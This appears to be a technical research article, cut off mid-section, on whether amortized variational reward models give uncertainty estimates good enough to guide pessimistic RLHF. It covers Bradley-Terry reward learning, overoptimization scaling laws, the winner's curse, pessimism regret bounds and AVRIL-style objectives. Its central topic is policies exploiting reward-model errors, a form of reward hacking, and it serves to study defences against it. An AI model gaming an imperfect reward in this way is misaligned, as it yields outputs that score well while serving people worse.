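# Can the uncertainty of amortized variational reward models guide pessimistic policy optimization?

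## Background: reward models, Bayesian posteriors and pessimism

A reward model is a neural network that scores another AI system's output by how highly people are likely to rate it. Developers of language models train a reward model on human or AI judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Because the reward model learns from a limited number of judgements, it makes mistakes, and training pushes the policy towards responses whose scores are too high.

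Pessimistic policy optimization is one proposed remedy. The reward model outputs an uncertainty along with each score, and training subtracts a penalty from the score where the uncertainty is large. An amortized variational reward model provides this uncertainty with little computation, because it outputs an approximate probability distribution over a response's reward in a single pass. The remedy depends on that distribution being wide where the reward model is wrong.

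### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most preference data consists of comparisons: an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard statistical model for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To train a reward model, developers adjust the network's weights to minimize the average of −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the response that the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other.

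Only the difference between rewards appears in the formula. Adding 10 to every reward leaves every probability the same, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level. Statisticians usually fix the level by convention. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero because this minimizes the sum of the variances of the estimated scores, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) imposes the same constraint in a Bayesian setting. The ambiguity is greater with language models because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves each prompt with its own unknown constant.

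The variance of a single reward means little unless we know what the reward is measured relative to. Suppose five reward models agree on every comparison, but each model's scores have shifted by a different constant. The spread of their raw scores can be large even though the models don't disagree. For this reason, *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty methods, includes a term in the training loss that pulls rewards towards zero, and describes this as a step that practitioners often overlook.

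### The objective that the policy is trained on

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is the language model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The coefficient β determines how strongly to penalize departures from the reference.

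The best policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), a known result that *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses as its starting point. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change this policy, so the Bradley-Terry ambiguity does no harm here, but errors on individual responses do. With β = 0.1, overestimating one response's reward by 0.5 multiplies its odds against the others by e^5, or about 148.

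A simpler way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It requires no training but still defines a new policy, whose divergence from the reference is usually calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Either the divergence or n can measure optimization pressure, meaning how hard the procedure searches for high scores.

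### Overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of what happens as a policy is optimized harder against a reward model. Tracking true quality throughout optimization would have required a prohibitive number of human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this "gold" model, held out 10% of them, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

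The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficient a measures the early gain, and b measures how quickly it declines. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of b. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did only slightly better than chance.

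One finding bears directly on the objective above. In these experiments the KL penalty bought nothing that stopping early would not have bought: the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty only made it stop sooner. (Gao and colleagues warn that this could be sensitive to their training settings.)

Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall in gold score to the policy leaving the region that the proxy's training data covered. This is their interpretation and they did not measure it separately, but much of the case for pessimism rests on it. Independent noise alone would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise, and the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). The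 gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it still rises. Outside the training data, the proxy can favor responses that are actually worse. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. A good uncertainty estimate would grow on those responses.

The later paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

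In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examine how far one can safely optimize with a given amount of data. They prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence budget. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed √(log M), but for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by a factor of only 1.4. They advise letting the divergence budget grow with log M and no faster.

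A divergence budget, though, penalizes the policy for moving towards an unfamiliar good response just as it does for an unfamiliar bad one. A penalty based on each response's own uncertainty could in principle be more selective.

### Posteriors and two kinds of uncertainty

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single number. A Bayesian reward model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible rewards before any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed comparisons (here, under Bradley-Terry) and rescales the result to sum to one, which gives the posterior. The posterior implies a mean reward μ(x, y) and a standard deviation σ(x, y) for any response y to a prompt x.

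Pessimism should penalize epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with more, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the judgements that more votes would not reduce. For example, suppose ten thousand annotators have voted on one pair of responses and split evenly. Nobody has voted on a second pair, and the posterior puts half its weight on a 90% chance that a person would prefer A and half on a 10% chance. The prediction is 50% for both pairs, and the variance of the next vote is 0.25. Essentially all of that variance is aleatoric for the first pair, while for the second pair 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is aleatoric.

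A reward model's variance can be epistemic or aleatoric (due to noise), depending on the modelling assumptions. As *RewardUQ* explains, the standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has one fixed true reward and that all the noise is in the preference label, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Some reward models instead treat the reward itself as random and learn a variance for it, and this learned variance is aleatoric.

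Calibration and coverage describe whether a model's stated uncertainties are right. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when it gives the favoured response a 70% chance of winning, that response should win about 70% of the time. Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated interval, so 95% intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time.

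Neither calibration nor coverage is sufficient alone. Both 50% predictions in the example can be perfectly calibrated, even though the uncertainty behind them is completely different. An interval can achieve full coverage by being uselessly wide. Measuring coverage of a reward also requires knowing the true reward, which is possible in a gold-model experiment but not with human annotators. Both measures are averages over a set of cases, so if 1% of a test set consists of the odd responses that optimization would produce, a model can do very badly on all of them with hardly any effect on the average.

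### Variational inference, mean-field and amortization

Computing a posterior exactly requires dividing by the evidence, p(D) = ∫ p(D | r) p(r) dr, which is the probability of the data D averaged over every reward r that the prior allows. This integral is intractable for most models of interest. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw samples from the posterior and are accurate in the limit, but slow. Variational inference instead chooses a convenient family of distributions and uses optimization to find the member q with the smallest KL divergence to the true posterior (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016, *Variational Inference*).

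That divergence also contains the unknown evidence, but a rearrangement gets round it:

log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q(r) ‖ p(r | D))

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | r)] − KL(q(r) ‖ p(r))

The left side of the first line does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the KL divergence between q and the posterior by the same amount. Because a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO is a lower bound on the log evidence, log p(D). In a reward model, the first term of the ELBO is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood averaged over rewards drawn from q, and the second term keeps q close to the prior. Where the comparisons provide little information, the second term dominates and q stays about as wide as the prior, which is the behavior pessimistic optimization needs.

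The first of two simplifications that usually follow is the mean-field assumption, under which q treats the unknown quantities as independent: q(r) = q₁(r₁) · q₂(r₂) · … This makes the optimization tractable, but it can also make q too narrow. The KL divergence being minimized penalizes q heavily for putting probability where the true posterior has little, and only lightly for putting little where the posterior has a lot. When the true posterior is a narrow diagonal ridge, an independent q has to shrink to fit inside it. Blei and colleagues note that this makes its variances too small, which statisticians call underdispersion.

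A mean-field approximation can understate the variance of individual rewards while overstating the variance of their differences. Suppose two rewards each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, as can happen when their common level is unknown. If the posterior is normal, the best mean-field approximation gives each reward a variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. But it gives their difference, which is what the comparisons inform, a variance of 0.38, nearly twice the true value of 0.2. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this sort for Bayesian linear regression in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. They show that the approximation is too narrow on average when test inputs come equally from all directions, but too wide when they resemble the training data.

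The second simplification is amortization. Classical variational inference runs a separate optimization for every input. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) instead describes training one network, the encoder, to map each input directly to the parameters of q, typically a mean and a variance for each unknown. Training maximizes the sum of the ELBOs over the whole dataset. After that, inference on a new input takes one pass through the network.

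Each simplification can reduce accuracy. The approximation gap is the accuracy lost because even the best member of the family differs from the true posterior. The amortization gap is the further accuracy lost when the encoder's output is worse than the best member for that input. In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) show that the amortization gap can vanish for what they call simple hierarchical models, which include many machine learning models, but not for some others, such as hidden Markov models.

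They ask whether an encoder can match separate optimizations on the data at hand. Policy optimization also requires the encoder to be reliable on responses outside that data. The training objective sums only over inputs in the dataset, so it doesn't directly constrain the encoder's output on a response unlike any of them, and the posterior width the encoder gives there is an extrapolation.

### Other sources of uncertainty

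*RewardUQ* compares the most common alternatives to amortized variational models. One is the ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately, often from different random starting points. The standard deviation of their scores estimates the uncertainty. To save computation, the models often share one large network and differ only in a small final part.

The Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the weights of a single trained model. The distribution is narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly worsen the fit and wide where it would make little difference. A Bayesian last layer does this only for the final linear layer and keeps the rest of the network fixed. Its uncertainty has the closed form √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the network's internal representation of the response and the matrix H accumulates the differences between preferred and rejected responses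 in the training data. Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction with random units in the network switched off each time and uses the spread of the results as its uncertainty.

None of these is exact either. Hahami and colleagues point out that the variance estimated from an ensemble of five has a relative error of about 71% from the small number of members alone.

### The penalty

The simplest pessimistic reward is μ − k·σ, the mean minus k standard deviations, which replaces r in the policy objective. Suppose response A has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and response B has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A has the higher mean, but with k = 1 the pessimistic reward is 1 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks higher.

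Some researchers instead take the lowest score in an ensemble, and others subtract a multiple of the variance σ² rather than the standard deviation σ. Hahami and colleagues derive μ − σ²/(2β) as the right penalized reward for a normal posterior under one formal notion of caution, with β taken from the policy objective so that no extra constant needs tuning. If the estimated σ is half of what it should be, a penalty proportional to σ is half the intended size, and one proportional to σ² is a quarter of it. Hahami and colleagues make calibration a precondition because the variance helps only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty.

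Whether an amortized variational reward model can guide a pessimistic policy depends on three questions. Does its variance measure ignorance about the reward rather than noise in the judgements? Is that variance accurate on data like the model's training data? Does it stay accurate on the outputs the optimizer finds, where the proxy and gold reward curves diverge?

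## What pessimism requires of an uncertainty estimate

An optimizer picks a response because its score is high, and scores can be high by mistake. A reward model that is accurate on average can therefore be badly wrong about the response the optimizer picks. The theory of pessimism is about when an uncertainty penalty corrects this error.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose 100 responses all have a true reward of 0, and a reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased, but the largest of the 100 errors averages about 2.5, so the top-scoring response looks about 2.5 better than it is.

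The intervals also fail for the winner. An interval of ±1.96 around each score contains the true reward for 95% of the responses, but the winner's interval contains its true reward only if none of the 100 errors exceeds 1.96. The probability of that is 0.975^100, or about 8%.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where people rank projects by estimated value and are then disappointed by the one they choose. In statistical inference, Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out that the usual measures of uncertainty are invalid for whichever candidate performed best. The effect can occur even with a single candidate if it has to pass a test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a harmful change with a true effect of −e. Developers measure the effect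 with a standard deviation of e and accept the change only if the measurement is positive. The measurement error averages zero over all trials, but about 1.53e over the trials in which they accept the change.

Selection also favors responses whose rewards the model estimates least accurately. Suppose again that every true reward is 0, but 90 of the responses have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and ten have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best score among the 90 averages about 0.25 and the best among the ten about 1.54, so the winner nearly always comes from the ten. If we subtract twice the error's standard deviation from each score, those averages become 0.05 and −0.46, and the winner usually comes from the 90. This works only if the reported standard deviations are larger for those ten responses.

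### Why an exact posterior would need no penalty

An exact Bayesian posterior avoids this effect because its estimates are already shrunk towards the prior. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* derives that the highest score overstates the true reward by (1 − h²) · s · κ on average, where h² is the share of the variance in scores that reflects true differences, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal variables as there are responses. Suppose that true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across responses, and that each score adds independent noise with a variance of 1. With 100 responses, the highest score averages 3.55 and the true reward behind it averages 1.77. The posterior mean multiplies each score by h², which is one half in this example, so its estimate for the highest-scoring response also averages 1.77.

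Under an exact posterior, every response's expected true reward given the data is its posterior mean μ. The optimizer's choice depends only on the data, so knowing that choice adds no information about the reward. For the same reason, a 95% posterior interval contains the chosen response's true reward 95% of the time, however many candidates the optimizer considered.

The policy objective is linear in the reward, so if the posterior were exact, maximizing expected reward would mean using the posterior mean μ with no penalty. A penalty would only make the policy avoid some uncertain choices with high expected reward. Justifying one therefore requires either risk aversion or doubt about the posterior. For neural reward models that doubt is well founded, because the prior is chosen for convenience and the inference is approximate.

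Immunity disappears quickly when the posterior is wrong. Suppose the reward model in the same example assumes that true rewards have a variance of 4 when the variance is really 1. It now multiplies scores by 0.8 and overstates the reward of the winner among 100 responses by about 1.06. Averaged over all responses, its 95% intervals are slightly cautious, covering the true reward about 97% of the time, but for the winner they cover it only about 83% of the time. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), drawing on their work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so under selection.

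More data reduces the effect of a wrong prior but does not correct a model of the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which the true outcome rises in a straight line as a treatment t increases from 0 until just before t = 1, then falls to 0 at t = 1. If the peak is at t = 0.99 and has a height of 1, an analyst who fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data, spread evenly over all values of t, gets a mean squared error of only about 0.003. The optimizer then picks t = 1, where the line predicts 0.995 but the true outcome is 0.

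Resampling cannot expose the error because every sample gives the same line. An ensemble of such lines would show no disagreement, and a Bayesian posterior over the slope would have zero width, so the penalty would be zero at the one point where it is needed.

More flexible models don't necessarily avoid illusory gains. Bastani and colleagues prove that regularization, which pulls estimates towards zero where data are sparse, can produce equally large ones even when the model family contains the truth. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, using data built so that no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60%.

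### A bound that holds for every response

If we can't rely on an exact posterior, what would be enough? Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, answer this for offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed dataset and can't try anything out. They call a function Γ an uncertainty quantifier if, with high probability over the draw of the dataset, it bounds the error everywhere at once. When each decision is a single step, as when a language model's whole response counts as one action, the condition is

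|r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)| ≤ Γ(x, y) for all prompts x and responses y simultaneously

where r̂ is the estimated reward and r the true one. The pessimistic policy picks the response ŷ with the highest r̂ − Γ. Let y* be the response that is truly best. Then:

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ), because the bound holds at ŷ

r̂(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*) − Γ(y*), because ŷ has the highest penalized score

r̂(y*) − Γ(y*) ≥ r(y*) − 2Γ(y*), because the bound holds at y*

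So the regret, meaning the reward lost by not choosing y*, is at most 2Γ(y*). For decisions with several steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the regret is at most twice the total uncertainty along the best policy's path. The same argument holds if we add a KL penalty to the objective and measure regret against the best policy for that objective.

The result no longer contains Γ(ŷ), so it doesn't matter how many bad responses the dataset covers poorly, as long as it covers the best one well. Suppose Γ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, and the dataset contains 100 observations of the best response. The guarantee is then the same whether a bad response has one observation or a million. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

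In the proof, an overestimate larger than Γ matters on any response the optimizer might reach, while an underestimate larger than Γ matters only at y*. A very large Γ everywhere satisfies the condition but makes the guarantee useless, and a Γ that is the same for every response leaves the ranking unchanged. A useful estimate has to be wide wherever the reward model greatly overestimates the reward and narrow on at least some good responses.

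Calibration is a weaker property because a few odd responses barely change an average. Suppose the reward model overestimates one in every thousand responses from the reference policy by more than Γ. Best-of-10 would draw at least one of these on about 1% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 on about 63%. Such a response won't always be selected, but its inflated score makes that more likely.

Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. So if a fraction p of the reference policy's responses violate the bound, the selected response violates it with probability at most n·p. Good average coverage therefore gives useful protection when n is small, but the guarantee weakens as n grows.

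If errors are normal with the reported standard deviations, widening intervals from ±1.96 to ±4.6 standard deviations is enough to contain all of 10,000 independent errors, rather than just one, with 95% probability. But if the reported standard deviation is ten times too small on a few odd responses, raising k enough to cover them would penalize every other response far too heavily.

The guarantee also doesn't establish that pessimism beats the alternatives in general. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) considers rules that score each option by its estimated value plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. Worst-case regret for a given number of observations of each option doesn't distinguish a pessimistic rule from a greedy or even an optimistic one. Pessimism does badly when the dataset hardly covers the best option. The case for pessimism in RLHF rests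 on the assumption that the reference policy and the annotators' comparisons already cover some of the good responses.

### Pessimism with pairwise comparisons

Jin and colleagues assume the dataset records rewards directly. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extends the idea to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of d features. In a language model, φ could be the network's internal representation just before its final layer.

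They fit θ by maximum likelihood, which gives θ̂, and compute a matrix Σ by averaging (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ over the n comparisons, where φ₁ and φ₀ are the features of the two responses. Σ is large in directions in which the compared responses often differed. For a single prompt, their pessimistic reward is

θ̂ · (φ − v) − f · √((φ − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − v))

Here λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse well defined, v is a reference point, and f sets the size of the penalty. The formula gives the response's lowest reward over all θ in an ellipsoid around θ̂. Zhu and colleagues prove that this ellipsoid contains the true θ with high probability. Their regret bound is again a constant times the width of the estimate at the best policy.

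They also construct a case in which ordinary maximum likelihood fails however much data it gets. There are four actions, and only two features differ between them:

| Action | Features | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one of a₂ with a₃. Although a₂ is worse than a₃ by one point, it wins that comparison with a probability of 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, and the resulting policy typically chooses a₁ or a₂ over a₄. Comparing a₁ with a₂ more often doesn't help, because they share the first feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret stays above 0.1 for every n.

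The penalty solves the problem because it differs by direction. The rewards of a₁ and a₂ relative to a₃ depend on the first feature, which only one comparison provides information about, so their penalties don't shrink as n grows. The reward of a₄ depends only on the second feature, so its penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as does the regret of the pessimistic policy. A reward model with a single overall error bar could not do this, even if the error bar had exactly the right average size.

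Uncertainty is measured relative to the reference point v because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature, which is the same for both, so the uncertainty of either action's absolute reward grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The first action's uncertainty relative to the second is at most 1. They suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

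The square root in the penalty has the same form as the uncertainty of a Bayesian last layer, so the method resembles subtracting k posterior standard deviations. However, the k that the theorem prescribes is too large to use in practice. It grows as √d, which is 64 for a representation of 4,096 numbers, because the ellipsoid has to cover errors in all d directions at once. It also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards allowed, because a comparison between two responses with very unequal rewards has a nearly certain outcome and so carries little information.

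A larger gap between the theorem and practice is that the algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network, as Zhu and colleagues note. Their extension of the error bound to nonlinear rewards also contains a term that more data does not remove. They present the usual KL penalty as one heuristic substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalize a response's distance from the starting model's typical responses in the internal space of a variational reward model. This penalty resembles the square-root term more closely than the KL penalty does, and they show that it is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that space. But a response can be close to the starting model's usual output in an aspect that no annotator compared. No theorem,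 then, supplies a valid Γ for a neural reward model, and experiments would have to test whether some multiple of the reported standard deviation can replace it.

### Deriving the size of the penalty

Hahami and colleagues approach the size of the penalty from robust optimization. Let p be the reward model's distribution over the reward of one response. An imaginary adversary replaces p with a less favorable distribution Q, but pays a cost of β times the KL divergence from p. The effective reward is the worst that the adversary can achieve:

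r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

To solve this, define Q* as p reweighted towards low rewards, so that Q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / C, with C = E_p[e^(−r/β)]. Writing out KL(Q ‖ Q*) and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log C

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and its minimum is zero, at Q = Q*. Therefore

r̃ = −β · log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). For other distributions, these are the first two terms of a series whose next term depends on the skewness.

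The common rules for combining an ensemble follow from this formula. As β grows, the adversary can change the weights less, and r̃ approaches the mean score. It approaches the lowest score in the ensemble as β goes to zero, because the adversary can then put all the weight on the worst case. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean keeps only the first two terms of the series.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the difference with an ensemble of ten in which eight members score a suspect response highly and two don't. Suppose the eight give it a 3 and the two give it a 0. The mean is then 2.4 and the variance is 1.44.

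| β | Exact effective reward | μ − σ²/(2β) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −4.80 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a reward far below the lowest reward from any ensemble member, which no interpretation of the ensemble can justify. The rule is exact for a normal posterior, which many variational reward models output, but in those models the normal shape is an assumption rather than a finding about the reward.

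The same mathematics can also justify optimism. Hahami and colleagues show that averaging over the uncertain reward in a standard Bayesian formulation of the policy problem flips the sign of the variance term, so the effective reward becomes μ + σ²/(2β). Pessimism comes from the decision to guard against errors in p by including an adversary.

If the penalty is tied to the β of the policy objective, developers have no way to correct a badly scaled σ. Suppose β = 0.1 and the true standard deviation is 0.5, so the penalty should be 1.25. If the reward model's estimate is 0.25, the penalty is 0.31. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(r̃/β), so this error multiplies the response's odds by about 12,000. Hahami and colleagues suggest that when a freely tuned coefficient has worked in practice, it may have been compensating for miscalibration, and that calibration becomes essential once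 theory fixes the coefficient. They also acknowledge that the adversary's β and the policy's β serve different purposes and need not be equal. If the two differ, developers again have a constant to tune.

### Errors of scale and errors of order

How much a wrong σ matters depends on whether it is wrong in the same way for every response. Suppose response A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while response B has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The penalized score μ − k·σ ranks A higher whenever k times the difference between the standard deviations (1.3) exceeds the difference between the means (1.0).

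| Reported standard deviations (A, B) | Scores with k = 1 (A, B) | A ranks higher when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 1.5 (correct) | 0.8, 0.5 | k > 0.77 |
| 0.1, 0.75 (both halved) | 0.9, 1.25 | k > 1.54 |
| 0.7, 0.7 (equal) | 0.3, 1.3 | never |

Halving both standard deviations reverses the choice at k = 1, but setting k = 2 restores the original scores. So developers can correct a scale error shared by all responses by tuning k, if they have a trustworthy measure of quality to tune against. But if the estimated standard deviation is 0.7 for both responses, B leads by 1.0 at every k. If the estimate is larger for A than for B, raising k increases B's lead.

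With the coefficient fixed at 1/(2β), even the shared scale error can reverse the ranking. At β = 0.5, the correct standard deviations give effective rewards of 0.96 for A and −0.25 for B, but the halved ones give 0.99 and 1.44. For A to rank first again, β would have to fall below about 0.28, which would also weaken the restraint on leaving the reference policy.

The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. A reward model might assign accurate standard deviations to familiar responses and ones that are too small to strange responses. It would look well calibrated on held-out data, but when a policy chooses between a familiar response and a strange one, the mistake is an error of order or close to one. If the model correctly assigns 0.2 to A but assigns 0.4 to B instead of 1.5, A ranks higher only when k exceeds 5, and a k that large would outweigh the differences in mean reward among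 ordinary responses.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, study how much a penalty improves when it accounts for differences in variance. They assume that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus independent normal noise of known variance, which excludes the correlated errors that real reward models make. Their method penalizes the policy more for changing the probability of a response whose reward is more uncertain. They prove that accounting for the variances does not increase the probability that the resulting policy is worse than the reference policy.

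They then simulated 1,000 responses. When the variances ranged from 3 to 100, the return of the variance-aware policy had a standard deviation of 0.04 across repetitions, against 0.13 for the other policy. The average returns were almost identical, at 4.644 and 4.643, so the variance-aware policy was more reliable but did not earn a higher reward. Some of that reliability may have come from smaller changes to the policy, because their theoretical comparison gives the variance-aware method a tighter budget. When the variances ranged only from 70 to 100, the standard deviations were 0.12 and 0.14. A reward model that assigns nearly the same uncertainty to every response does little to help a pessimistic policy choose between them, even if the average uncertainty is correct.

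## How amortized reward models produce a variance, and what it measures

An amortized reward model outputs a variance for everything it scores, and the training objective determines what that variance measures. Several published objectives derive from AVRIL, a method designed mainly for medical decisions rather than language models.

### AVRIL: a reward distribution learned from demonstrations

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) aims to recover a reward from demonstrations, which are records of the situations (states) an expert faced and the actions the expert took. In the paper's main example, a state is the condition of a patient in intensive care, and the action is whether to put the patient on a ventilator. Many rewards could explain the same actions, so the paper's method, AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning), estimates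 a posterior over rewards. Earlier Bayesian methods sampled thousands of rewards by Markov chain Monte Carlo and had to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each one. AVRIL avoids this by training two networks together in a single run.

One network, the reward encoder, takes a state s, and optionally an action a, and outputs the mean μ and variance σ² of a normal distribution q over the reward R(s, a). The prior for each reward is a standard normal distribution.

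The other network estimates Q(s, a), the expected total future reward after taking action a in state s, discounted by a factor γ per step. AVRIL assumes the expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp(c · Q(s, a)), where c measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. Training the Q-network to make the recorded actions likely is ordinary imitation learning and does not use the reward encoder.

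A third term connects the two networks. By the Bellman equation, the reward for a step equals, on average, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. AVRIL evaluates this difference under the encoder's distribution and raises its log density. For each recorded transition, training maximizes

log P(a | s) − KL(q(R(s, a)) ‖ N(0, 1)) + λ · log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

where λ sets the strength of the Bellman term. Chan and van der Schaar admit that the shortcut is "theoretically suspect", because Q-values belong to one particular reward and a single Q-network cannot represent a whole distribution of them. The shortcut also has a consequence for the variance. In a true ELBO, the likelihood is an average over rewards drawn from q, so the data directly affect the width of q. In AVRIL's objective the likelihood term contains no reward at all. The expert's actions can influence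 σ only through the Bellman term.

AVRIL predicted clinicians' decisions about as well as, or better than, the best competing methods. The evidence about its uncertainty comes from a small gridworld, in which the encoder was a table with a separate entry for every state. There, σ appeared to be higher in states that the expert had visited less. Chan and van der Schaar never subtract σ from a reward, and their conclusion leaves open how to use the uncertainty for safe imitation.

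### AVA and MAVRL

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) apply AVRIL to text in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Their method, AVA, adds two output heads to a transformer. One gives a Q-value for every possible next token, and the other gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward at each position. AVA uses AVRIL's objective, summed over tokens.

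For comparison data, AVA raises the likelihood of the preferred response, lowers that of the rejected one, and adds a term that widens the gap between their expected final rewards. These additions involve Q-values or mean rewards, so σ still depends only on the KL and Bellman terms. The language model then trains on the sum of its tokens' expected rewards, which does not include the variance.

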